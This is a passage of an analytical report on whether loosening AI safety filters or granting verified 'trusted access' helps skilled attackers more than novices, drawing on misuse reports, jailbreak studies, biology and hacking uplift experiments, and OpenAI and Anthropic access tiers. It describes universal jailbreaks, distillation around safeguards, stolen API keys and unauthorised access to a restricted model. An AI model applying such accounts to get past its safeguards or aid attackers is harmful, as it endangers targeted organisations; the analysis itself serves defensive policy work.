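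Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may have contributed, but they point to the growing number of requests for help with activity inside victims' networks. That is reasonable supporting evidence, though the changes in individual techniques were fairly small and the typical account used 16 techniques in both halves of the year. Future figures will be even harder to interpret because Anthropic has used the study's results to expand its detection of techniques associated with high scores, so it should catch more high-scoring accounts even if attackers don't change their behavior.

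The September report has a different selection bias because Anthropic chose its most notable and novel cases, which it says aren't typical. They are good evidence that a lone activist or a Russian spy can benefit from AI, but they can't show how common either is. Picking the most striking cases every year could also make it seem that attackers were becoming more sophisticated even if the average attacker was not.

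### Before and after a loosening

None of these reports compares misuse before and after a company loosened its restrictions. The September report comes closest, finding that only one misuse case involved Fable or Mythos models. That case concerned distillation, which means collecting a model's answers and training another model on them to copy its abilities.

The Chinese AI company Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking abilities but gave up after the safeguards spoiled its results. Its employees switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they thought these were less well protected. This is direct evidence that strict filters can turn away a skilled, well-funded group. It also suggests that such a group might return if the filters were loosened, although a company collecting millions of answers needs a much more permissive service than a hacker who wants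 a single answer.

The absence of other Fable cases is some evidence that the original filters worked, but almost none about who benefited when Anthropic relaxed them. The report covers only about two months of Fable 5's public use, all of it before Anthropic first loosened the cyber filters. Anthropic loosened the biology filters in August, which left investigators only a few weeks to notice any new misuse.

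To compare who benefits from a loosening, a company would need to apply the same detection system to traffic from before and after the change, and know what share of novices and experts it catches. It could estimate those shares by hiring testers with different levels of skill to misuse the service, without warning its investigators, and counting how many they found. Suppose they caught 60% of the novices and 10% of the experts. If a loosening then led to 30 more bans of novices and 10 more of experts, the real increases would be about 50 novices and 100 experts. The ban figures alone would have suggested that novices benefited most.

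## Do skilled attackers need looser rules?

Reports on banned accounts describe what attackers did with AI, but not what they would have done if the service had refused. Someone blocked by a filter can try to get past it, switch to another model, or do the work without AI. If any of these is easy, loosening the filter helps them little. Skilled attackers often have at least one easy option, so many of them don't need looser rules. The main exception is when a well-guarded model can do things no other available model can.

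### The cost of getting past the safeguards

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has experts pose as attackers and try to defeat the safeguards on leading models. They look for universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of harmful requests. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the testers had found one in every system they examined. But safeguards against biological misuse had become much harder to defeat. An expert needed 10 minutes to defeat them on one model, using a weakness that was already public. Another model, released six months later, took over 7 hours and required a new jailbreak. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

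Progress was uneven. Simple, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent models, and requests outside biology were often much easier to unblock. More capable models weren't reliably better protected. How well a system resisted attack depended mostly on how much effort the company had put into defending it.

Testers have also broken cyber safeguards within hours. The Decoder reports that AISI needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI couldn't confirm how well the final version worked. The security company Penligent, citing OpenAI's documentation, says AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch. OpenAI fixed the ones AISI reported. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 may be harder to break. Testers hired by Anthropic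 spent about 74 hours on it without getting a complete exploit from that model alone, but their tests differed from AISI's.

A few hours of expert work is not much effort for a jailbreak that an attacker can reuse. If a jailbreak takes 7 hours to find and then works for 100 requests, the attacker spends about 4 minutes per request, and looser rules would save only that time. If the company fixes the weakness after 10 requests, the time rises to 42 minutes per request. Catching and repairing jailbreaks quickly can therefore matter as much as making them hard to find. Real attackers also risk losing their accounts, which AISI's testers presumably don't have to worry about.

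Skilled attackers have more to gain from looser rules when the old filter was strong. Looser rules would have saved an expert almost no time when a jailbreak took 10 minutes, but they could save a lot if it now takes weeks. Novices, by contrast, mostly depend on published jailbreaks, which stop working once the company fixes them.

### Do jailbreaks spoil the answers?

A jailbreak can get past a model's refusal and still produce a bad answer. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this with harmless biology and mathematics questions whose answers are easy to check. They made models refuse these questions, then used eight known jailbreaks to get answers anyway. Some jailbreaks barely affected accuracy, but one cut it by up to 92% in mathematics. The jailbreaks that got past refusals most often didn't give better answers, and larger models lost about as much accuracy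 as smaller ones.

Jailbreaking seems to reduce a model's accuracy less than it used to, so looser rules would probably give skilled attackers quicker answers but not much better ones. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using multiple-choice science questions. The jailbreaks came from Anthropic's bug bounty programme, British and American government testers, and academic papers. On average, the small Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy, while Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% when allowed to reason at length. The earlier study's largest model was Llama 3.1 405B, much less capable than Opus 4.6, so the two results are compatible.

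The jailbreaks behind these averages differed greatly. On the three models that Anthropic protects with its biology classifiers, most of the 28 jailbreaks almost never got past the classifier. Some complex ones got past it more than half the time but reduced the model's accuracy by roughly a third. The best attack available, an automated one, got past it 92–100% of the time and reduced accuracy by less than 5%.

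If the company loosened its filter, an attacker who can run the best attack would therefore get only slightly better answers, while someone with a weaker jailbreak would get much better ones. The largest gain in quality may go to people who are moderately good at getting past safeguards.

These results may understate how much jailbreaks reduce a model's performance in practice. Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of prompting for each jailbreak and counted the best score, but an attacker without the correct answers can't tell which way worked best. In a preliminary test on a longer task that the model carried out by itself, a subset of the jailbreaks cut performance by 40% on average. However, Penligent says the jailbreaks AISI found for GPT-5.6 appeared to preserve its performance on hacking tests. The average jailbreak can reduce performance much more than the one an expert would choose.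 Zhu and colleagues advise companies not to rely on jailbreaks degrading a model's answers when they argue that the model is safe.

### Using a different model

An attacker can avoid the filter entirely by downloading a model. They can then cheaply remove the refusals the developer trained into it and switch off any classifier that comes with it. The developer can't fix these weaknesses afterwards because the downloaded copy doesn't run on the developer's computers.

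The value of this option depends on how good the downloadable models are. In July 2026 UK AISI reported that two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI and its American counterpart also tested Kimi K3, another downloadable model, and found that it trailed the leading closed US models.

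Closed models can also be substitutes for each other. Schneier on Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that anyone could use GPT-5.5, while Anthropic offered its comparable Mythos model only to selected organisations. GPT-5.5 had safeguards, but AISI defeated them in six hours. The post also links to an analysis of a smaller, cheaper model that did just as well when the user supplied more scaffolding (the instructions and software around the model). That option mostly suits skilled users.

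The same is true of specialised biology models. Developers can make a downloadable model safer by leaving dangerous material out of its training data. AISI found in October 2026 that this worked well for protein models without much damage to their legitimate uses, but that further training might undo it. Someone with suitable data and the skill to train a model could perhaps restore what was left out, but most novices couldn't.

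Most published experiments compare a new model with the internet instead of the best alternative model. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an exception. Before releasing Beam, the company tested whether Beam helped novices plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus more than Kimi K3 did. The trial was too small to give a statistically significant result. It also included only novices, so it provides little evidence about whether an expert would have a reason to switch from Kimi K3 to Beam.

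### Biology on paper and in the laboratory

Four studies compared novices using AI with novices using only the internet. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 people on difficult biology questions and computing tasks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. AISI asked people without a scientific background to write a laboratory procedure for recovering a virus. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues at Amazon, 2026) asked 527 non-experts to plan attacks in invented scenarios. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used AI.

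Only one of the four put people in a real laboratory and published detailed results. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) gave 153 novices eight weeks to work on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the methods or told them which materials to use.

| Study | Task | Result with AI, compared with the internet alone |
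|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Questions and computing tasks | 4.16 times as accurate |
| UK AISI | Writing a laboratory procedure | 4.7 times the odds of a feasible one |
| Gupta and colleagues | Planning an attack | Clear improvement for radiological weapons, but not for chemical, biological or nuclear ones |
| Hong and colleagues | Laboratory work | 5.2% completed the core tasks, against 6.6% without AI |

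AI helped novices much more on paper than in the laboratory. Only four people with AI and five without finished the laboratory tasks, so the completion rates in the last row can't rule out a moderate benefit. Participants with AI got further through most of the individual steps, and those who succeeded at growing cells did so about six days sooner. But the models often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimate that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models dated from mid-2025, so newer ones might help more.

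Amazon's study also shows that a good answer may not provide much uplift. Experts judged the AI's instructions to be expert-level in 19% of the biological plans, yet those plans weren't clearly better than plans made with a search engine. But Gupta and colleagues used a strict test, counting an improvement only if AI raised scores by at least a tenth of the scale both when people wrote a plan from scratch and when they revised an existing one. A smaller benefit could still matter to someone already close to succeeding.

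Safeguards hardly held these novices back in either study. In the laboratory study, the models had no safety classifiers switched on, so its result is a rough upper limit on what novices would have gained in that laboratory if companies had loosened the classifiers on those models. In Zhang and colleagues' study the safeguards were on, but 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting the information they needed. Loosening the safeguards would have added little there too, because they were hardly blocking anyone. This conclusion doesn't apply to the much stricter biology filters on Fable 5 at launch.

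Amazon's follow-up comes closest to testing a change in the rules. After Amazon found the problem with radiological weapons, it trained the model to resist such requests and updated its content filter. When Amazon repeated the test, the model no longer exceeded the threshold. Undoing those changes would presumably restore much of the help that novices had lost. Skilled attackers might have lost less, but the study didn't test this because it deliberately excluded people with more training.

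None of the four studies gave AI to experts, so they can't show who gains most. Zhang and colleagues had expert scores for four of their question sets, and novices with AI beat the experts on three. But the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time. AI may have let novices catch up with unassisted experts, but experts with AI might still have outscored them.

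A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), suggests that people with intermediate expertise may gain the most. People with basic university training can ask more precise questions than complete novices and judge the answers better. Experts from a neighbouring field can use AI to fill in what they don't know. Specialists in the field are more likely to gain speed and help with troubleshooting than new abilities. This is plausible, though Hong and colleagues found no clear sign that participants with more biology experience benefited more from AI when growing cells. Nearly all the participants were novices, however, so the study couldn't really test the idea.

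### Breaking into computers

In a cybersecurity experiment, *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) had 24 novices and 24 experts work out what two compiled programs did without seeing their source code, a task known as reverse engineering. Each person had AI help with only one of the programs. Novices understood the code at nearly twice the rate with AI as without it, which brought them level with the experts. The experts hardly improved, and the AI sometimes misled them about vulnerabilities.

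This experiment is the most direct support for the view that skilled people gain least, but it took place in 2024 and 2025, when the AI could only offer explanations, suggest names for parts of the code and point out possible flaws. Today's models can carry out much of an attack themselves, which could save an expert far more work.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested that kind of AI in a more recent experiment, *Beyond Automation*. They gave 40 people eight hours each to break into a test network. They paired participants with similar experience and gave one person in each pair a coding agent running on a DeepSeek model. Another copy of the agent worked alone.

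| | People without AI | People with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 26.75 | 65.95 | 76 |
| Best score | 158 | 135 | 76 |
| Reached the internal network | 15% | 65% | No |

The person with AI scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs. The AI alone also scored well, but it found many flaws on the outer part of the network without getting further in. Several people with AI got deeper because they redirected it when it was stuck or about to stop. A novice who just hands the task to the AI might therefore get a long list of flaws but no way into the most valuable systems. The highest score came from someone without AI, so at least one very good tester could do well without it. The study doesn't show whether the more experienced participants gained more or less from AI than the others.

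Yu and colleagues picked the DeepSeek model partly because it rarely interrupts penetration testing for safety reasons. Anthropic still blocks this work on Fable 5.2, but the participants got a great deal of help with it from DeepSeek without any company loosening its rules. The AI cost about 5% of the roughly $150 each participant was paid. An attacker whom Anthropic refused could also use the DeepSeek model, and would lose only the difference in quality between the two models.

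### Scoring a loosening like a jailbreak

Anthropic's draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks gives a way to combine these considerations. It scores a jailbreak on four axes, adds up the scores and converts the total into a level from 0 to 4. Each level is several times more serious than the one below. The first two axes measure what the attacker gets, and the other two measure how soon the jailbreak could become a real problem. The same axes can be used to assess a loosening of the rules, though the scores on two of them are almost automatic.

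| Axis | A jailbreak scores high if | How a loosening would score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Its results go far beyond what existing tools can do | Depends on the newly allowed answers |
| Breadth | It works for many targets or kinds of attack | Depends on how much the company allows |
| Ease of weaponization | Turning it into an attack takes little effort or skill with AI | Usually high, because a plain request works |
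| Discoverability | It is public or easy to find | High, because users only have to ask |

If the capability gain is zero, Anthropic rates the jailbreak 0 overall, however easy it is to find and use. It measures the gain against the tools available at the time, which is why the Log4Shell jailbreak described earlier falls from serious to zero. Likewise, loosening a rule could be almost harmless a year after a model comes out, even if it would be reckless at release.

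The last two axes measure obstacles that looser rules remove. People who are good at jailbreaking had probably overcome them already, so removing the obstacles mainly helps people who are bad at it.

For example, letting everyone search source code for flaws with Fable 5.1 would score close to zero for capability gain, because Opus 5 already found about as many. The same permission could score higher for Fable 5.2, which is more capable.

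The scale lowers the capability score when a jailbreak produces many useless results along with the good ones, because the attacker then needs expertise to sort them. This could hide how much experts gain. Suppose a model suggests 20 possible flaws, of which two are real. A novice might not know which two to pursue, but an expert could check all 20 in an afternoon and save weeks of searching. Scoring the capability gain separately for novices and experts would avoid this problem.

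### When experts have no substitute

The argument that experts gain little from looser rules is weakest for the most capable models. If a restricted model can do something that neither an expert working by hand nor any other available model can do, the expert's alternatives are worth very little. For example, Anthropic tries to stop Fable 5 from finding the very complex vulnerabilities that usually only top security experts can identify. A large supply of these could be valuable even to a top expert, who can't look everywhere at once, whereas a novice would still need an exploit to use them.

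The shrinking time gap between open and closed models is less reassuring than it sounds, because the gap in ability can grow at the same time. AISI measures the difficulty of cyber tasks by how long they would take a human expert. In 2025 it estimated that the length of tasks the best models could complete was doubling about every eight months. At that rate, a model eight months behind could manage tasks half as long. AISI has since found that the doubling is speeding up. If it now takes four months, a model only six months behind can manage tasks about a third as long.

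Something similar could happen in biology. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that AI agents outperformed the typical human expert at tasks including DNA-fragment design and laboratory automation. If the best models keep improving at such work, specialists may start to gain new abilities as well as speed, which the experiments on novices would not detect.

Skilled attackers may not need looser rules if a model is easy to jailbreak. They stand to gain most from looser rules when a model is well ahead of the alternatives and its safeguards are hard to defeat. Companies have the most reason to guard such models closely, so they are likely to take the most care before loosening the rules on them.

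An expert's gain from looser rules is also temporary, because other models eventually catch up. AISI argues that strong safeguards on the best models can create an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders know what AI can do but attackers can't yet easily use it. If downloadable models take four to seven months to catch up, a company that loosens its filter on release day gives skilled attackers the capability that much sooner. Waiting greatly reduces their gain, but it also delays defenders unless the company can give them access first.

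## Does giving more freedom only to verified users change who benefits?

With trusted access, a company loosens its rules only for users it has verified, so that defenders can get a powerful model before attackers do. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October 2026, argues that this is urgent because there is a limited "defender's window" before advanced hacking abilities become widely available.

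Trusted access probably keeps out most people with harmful aims. But the few who get in are likely to be skilled, and many honest users can't get the access that would help them most.

### How OpenAI's programme grew

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot in February 2026. Individuals could verify their identity through an automated check, and security teams that needed a more permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only level. Verified users still weren't allowed to create malware, steal data or test systems without permission. OpenAI also promised defenders $10 million in credits.

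OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced in April that the company was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, though these figures are planned rather than actual enrolment. The highest tiers got GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refused fewer requests and could analyse compiled programs without their source code. OpenAI warned that it might limit access where it couldn't see what users were doing, such as when they reached the model through another company's platform.

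By May, OpenAI offered three levels of access: ordinary GPT-5.5, the same model with looser safeguards for verified defenders, and GPT-5.5-Cyber for specialists such as penetration testers. OpenAI at first offered GPT-5.5-Cyber only to people who protect critical infrastructure.

### One request at three levels

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how each access level handles a request about a publicly known flaw in React Server Components, which developers use to build websites. The user asks for a working exploit and a document explaining it. A defender could use these to confirm that a fix works, and an attacker could use them to break into sites that haven't been fixed.

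When a user asks for an exploit, the ordinary service either blocks the request and suggests applying for trusted access, or declines and offers safer help, such as a tool that finds affected versions. For the same request from a verified user, GPT-5.5 writes the exploit, a vulnerable server to test it on, and instructions.

The user then asks the model to run the exploit against a live website. GPT-5.5 declines even for a verified user, but GPT-5.5-Cyber writes a tool that scans the site for weak points, attempts the exploit and records what any compromised machine sends back. It tries the tool on the local test server and gets in.

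The second request doesn't show that the user has permission to attack the website. OpenAI reserves this level for authorised work, but it has checked the person rather than the target. A penetration tester with a contract could send the same request as one who has picked a stranger's site. OpenAI acknowledges that it needs more confidence about which systems users are targeting, and whether they have permission, before it can widen access.

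### What the tiers allow in late 2026

In August OpenAI reorganised the programme into two tiers, Daybreak Blue for most defenders and Daybreak Red for advanced work such as developing exploits. Axios reported that many defenders had been facing high refusal rates on the leading models.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives more detail on the test mentioned earlier, which used advanced requests such as getting around a login and combining several exploits. The ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol responded to 1.5% of these requests, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, which is available only in Red, responded to 95%. Blue removed the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol, but this raised its rate only to 2.0% because the model itself still refused. Red's older model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, responded to 57.3%. Red therefore provides almost all the extra freedom for attack-like work, though Blue may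 help much more with ordinary defensive tasks, which this test didn't cover.

Red has also become more valuable to anyone admitted to it. OpenAI said that GPT-5.5-Cyber was mainly more permissive than GPT-5.5, not more capable. It trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to be better at finding and exploiting flaws, and used it to find over 400 vulnerabilities in the core of a popular operating system. In November it released the more capable GPT-6 Cyber.

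OpenAI's current guide to the programme lists what each tier unlocks. The table shows some of the models.

| Model | Without approval | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the user's organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
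| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

Individuals can apply only for Blue, although a few have Red as an exception. An independent researcher who passes every check therefore faces the same safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship model, as someone who has never applied.

### Anthropic's programmes

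In April 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected organisations access to the Mythos Preview model to secure their software. Anthropic's separate Cyber Verification Program reduced the filters on its less capable Opus and Sonnet models for verified security workers.

The two have since largely merged. In September, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, the less restricted version of Fable 5.1, to only a set of US organisations, according to the company's *Made with Fable 5.1*. In October, Anthropic added Mythos 5.1 to the Cyber Verification Program and split the programme into three tiers. The company's guide for applicants, *Cyber Verification Program*, describes the tiers.

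| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether flaws are real | Penetration testing, developing exploits | Attack tests on systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

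In April Anthropic chose which organisations could use Mythos, but by October an independent researcher could apply with a paid account, a photo ID, possibly a live selfie and a description of their security work. The higher tiers require much more, including background checks and devices that the organisation controls. Anthropic and the US government together review every application for Specialized Access. Members of Project Glasswing move into that tier without a new review for current models.

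Some activities remain forbidden in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data. Approval also leaves Anthropic's biology filters unchanged.

Access for biologists is at an earlier stage. Anthropic developed its Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government to let professionals use Mythos 5.1 for research. By September the program had enrolled its first participants, and Anthropic planned to admit more. It kept other biology and chemistry researchers on its Opus models. Anthropic also offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions, but a biologist could receive one and still face the same restrictions.

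OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* accepts only selected institutions that have a service agreement with the company. OpenAI reviews their biosafety controls, security controls and proposed work. Approved institutions get more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, but the models still block anything associated with weapons. A university laboratory without such an agreement can't apply, however good its safety record.

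### Why checking people can help

By the formula introduced earlier, attackers get less than their share of the newly allowed requests if a loosening allows a smaller fraction of malicious requests (m) than of harmless ones (b). A filter that reads only the text can't keep m below b when attackers and defenders send the same words, as they might with the React exploit, so attackers get exactly their share. That share may be large for a request like this, because people who want a working exploit are more likely to be attackers than people who want help with a rash are.

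An identity check provides information that the request doesn't contain. In an invented example, 9,000 professionals, 500 unskilled offenders and 500 skilled attackers all ask for a working exploit in the same words. If the company offers exploits only to verified users, 80% of the professionals, 4% of the skilled attackers and none of the unskilled offenders pass the check.

| | Professionals answered | Unskilled offenders answered | Skilled attackers answered | Malicious share |
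|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company allows the request for everyone | 9,000 | 500 | 500 | 10% |
| The company allows it only for verified users | 7,200 | 0 | 20 | 0.3% |

With verification, a professional gets an answer 80% of the time (b) and an attacker 2% of the time (m), so the professional is 40 times as likely to get one. A filter using only the text could not achieve this ratio.

But all 20 attackers who get in are skilled. If the company previously refused everybody, these 20 are the only attackers who gain from the loosening. Trusted access can therefore give attackers much less than their share of the benefit, with all of it going to the skilled ones.

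The example also assumes that each person sends one request. If an attacker gets hold of a verified account and sends another 780 requests, the malicious share returns to 10%. Automated hacking tools could do this quickly, so a single compromised account could cancel much of the benefit of verifying thousands of people.

The pass rates matter a great deal, but the real ones are unknown. OpenAI and Anthropic describe the checks in detail in their guides but don't report how many attackers the checks stop or how many honest applicants they reject.

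### Who is left out

Verification is quick for some independent researchers. AppSec Santa (2026) describes a researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved the same afternoon. That is one case from the programme's early weeks, but it fits the current two-day target for Defense Access. The greater obstacle is that individuals can't move up to a higher tier. A bug bounty hunter, who looks for flaws in companies' products in return for rewards, can get help confirming a flaw but can't apply for the tier meant for developing exploits.

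Small organisations can find it hard to qualify for verified access. A security firm applying for Red Team Access needs one recognised proof, such as an accreditation or a recent public credit for discovering a vulnerability. Without one, it needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, at least two testers with qualifications in offensive security, and a recent contract, report or client reference. A firm that is new or has only one tester can't qualify by this second route. Firms also need separate approval to use Claude for client work, which is all that many penetration testers do.

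An in-house testing team at an organisation that isn't a security firm must show that the organisation has a security programme, for example through a formal certificate or a bug bounty scheme that has run for at least a year. A large bank probably has such evidence already, but a charity with two IT staff probably doesn't.

OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and technical support for people who protect essential services, in the United States and elsewhere. This could help organisations that lack money or expertise, but it won't help an independent researcher who already pays for an account and can't apply for Red.

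Students can apply for verified access. The college defenders whose requests models often refused could apply to Anthropic as individuals, or their university could apply for them. OpenAI includes security education among the work it wants to support, though individual applicants must be at least 18. But someone still learning security has little work to describe and few qualifications to show, even though learning may be why they need the model.

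Location also affects who gets verified. An October 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* says the company considers an organisation's legal environment and the risks that someone could divert the technology or compel the organisation to share access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These rules may keep out some state-backed attackers, who are among the most skilled. But an honest company in a country that Anthropic considers risky may fail verification because of its government's behaviour rather than its own.

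Access can also depend on which software someone uses. In a forum thread titled *Anthropic Cybersecurity Verification Program*, someone who used Claude through the coding tool Cursor asked how to join and was told that Cursor offered the option to enterprise teams but not to people on individual plans. In its current guide, Anthropic tells such users to ask their platform.

People who can't get verified still have the ordinary service, and some can switch to a more permissive model from another company. But trusted access may make companies slower to relax the ordinary rules. Large security firms are well placed to press for change, and once they have trusted access, they have less reason to complain about the rules for everyone else.

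### Who might get in

In the best-known case of unauthorised access to a restricted model, a small group on a private Discord channel reached Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing (The Next Web, *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*). Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, adds that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's location using information that hackers had earlier taken from Mercor, a company that helps train AI.

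Members of the group were reportedly still using Mythos about two weeks later, though not for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a contractor's systems and had found no evidence that its core systems were affected. The careful selection of Glasswing members didn't stop the group, because it didn't need to pose as a member. The incident was a serious failure of access control, but it isn't evidence that a harmful applicant can pass the identity checks.

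It also shows that getting past trusted access can take different skills from jailbreaking. The group needed an insider's access and some detective work, not a clever prompt. A jailbreaking expert may have neither, but a hacker who breaks into companies for a living already knows how to steal access.

Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report shows how such a hacker might do it. The suspected ShinyHunters members mentioned earlier stole keys for AI services while breaking into several organisations. A key is a code that lets software use a service without a person logging in. They used one key for roughly three weeks, during which they compromised a French retail chain, probed an identity company and continued to attack a nonprofit they had already broken into.

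Attackers can search for exposed keys systematically. One suspected ShinyHunters member downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and automatically searched them for passwords and keys that developers had left in the code.

Anthropic doesn't say that the AI key belonged to a verified customer, so the case is strong evidence that criminals steal AI access and use it for attacks, but not that they have broken into a trusted access programme. A criminal who stole a verified customer's key would also get that customer's permissions and could use them under a legitimate company's name.

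An attacker might also pass the checks with genuine paperwork. One suspected ShinyHunters member claimed to have collected legitimate bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that they had also broken into and extorted. The only evidence is the attacker's own claim, but it is easy to believe because finding a flaw takes the same skill whether one reports it or exploits it.

Proof of expertise excludes unskilled offenders well but is much worse at distinguishing skilled attackers from skilled defenders. Anthropic invites bug bounty hunters, among others, to apply for Defense Access, and its advice on evidence mentions public bug bounty profiles. An extortionist with a record of real payments could therefore look like an ideal applicant. Similarly, credit for discovering a vulnerability shows that a security firm is competent, but not what else it does with the flaws it finds.

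Requiring a real name probably deters more attackers than requiring expertise does. Someone who plans to extort companies has good reason not to give Anthropic a passport and a selfie. Stealing a verified account or using a false identity is more attractive to them than applying honestly, so the security of verified accounts may matter more than the standard for approving them.

### Stronger logins, monitoring and limits on resale

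The companies have tightened login rules as their models have improved. In June OpenAI began requiring phishing-resistant logins for individuals using its most permissive cyber models, and in September it required hardware security keys for all individual accounts in Daybreak. Organisations using GPT-6 Cyber through their own software must also connect from approved internet addresses.

Anthropic requires verified organisations to replace any keys at least every seven days, and those in its two higher tiers must turn keys off on its developer platform. From 15 December 2026, Defense Access will no longer allow long-lived keys either.

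Under the seven-day rule, the key that suspected ShinyHunters hackers used for three weeks would have expired within a week, and they would have had to steal its replacement to keep going. A week may still be plenty of time, since in one of the attacks they went from a single stolen login token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Short-lived keys limit how long a thief can keep attacking, but hardware keys and approved addresses have a better chance of stopping a thief from using stolen credentials at all.

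Monitoring is meant to catch anyone who gets past these controls. Anthropic generally requires verified users to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse, although some organisations are exempt. Verification helps because the company can compare what customers do with the work they said they would do. But it also makes some misuse harder to detect, because approved penetration testers spend all day doing what an attacker would do, and a thief using a tester's account would be hard to tell apart from the tester.

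Both companies also forbid customers to resell or pass on verified access. Without this rule, one approved company could let in thousands of unchecked people, and the share of malicious users would rise back towards its level among the public. The rule won't stop people who steal access. Only technical controls can limit them, such as Anthropic's cap of 75 users for Red Team Access and OpenAI's requirement that administrators switch on the extra permissions.

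OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes another safeguard. The company trained the model to stay within the scope that researchers set. This should help an honest tester whose AI agent might otherwise access someone else's systems. It does less to stop a dishonest tester, who can include the victim's systems in the scope.

### Privacy and private gatekeeping

The essay *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions on Violative Cyber Content* compares Anthropic's programmes to banks' identity checks on customers. Banks establish what is normal for each customer and investigate anything unusual. The essay objects that Claude likewise rejects commands that stand out from a baseline, and questions whether Anthropic's motive is safety or protection from lawsuits.

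Flagging unusual activity affects who benefits, much more than the motive does. Original security research is unusual almost by definition, so the people with the most to contribute may trigger the most alerts. Both companies admit that approved users can still have legitimate work blocked.

Verified users also give up a good deal of privacy. They hand over identity documents and often a record of their work, which may include unfixed flaws in their own or a client's systems. Anthropic's answer is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which keeps the data in storage the customer controls and, by default, leaves any human review to the customer. It is meant for eligible organisations, so it doesn't solve the problem for an individual researcher, and it wasn't yet generally available when Anthropic last updated its guide.

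OpenAI seems to share some of the concern about gatekeeping. In April it wrote that it wasn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and promised clear, objective criteria that it could increasingly automate. But under its current guide, access also depends on an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider security ecosystem, which is hard to judge objectively, and paying doesn't guarantee approval.

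Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. Rejected applicants may reapply after seven days, which helps someone who forgot a document but not someone rejected because of their country or customers. In the highest tier, the US government's role means that a private company doesn't decide alone, but also that a power company outside the US may need the US government's cooperation to test its own grid with the best tools.

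These decisions also affect competition. Anthropic sells Claude Security, a product that uses Mythos 5.1 to scan code for vulnerabilities. Other companies can apply to build defensive products on its verified models only if their customers can't direct the model or see its raw output. This restriction has a sound safety reason, since those customers haven't passed any checks. But it means Anthropic sets the terms on which some of its competitors can use its best models.
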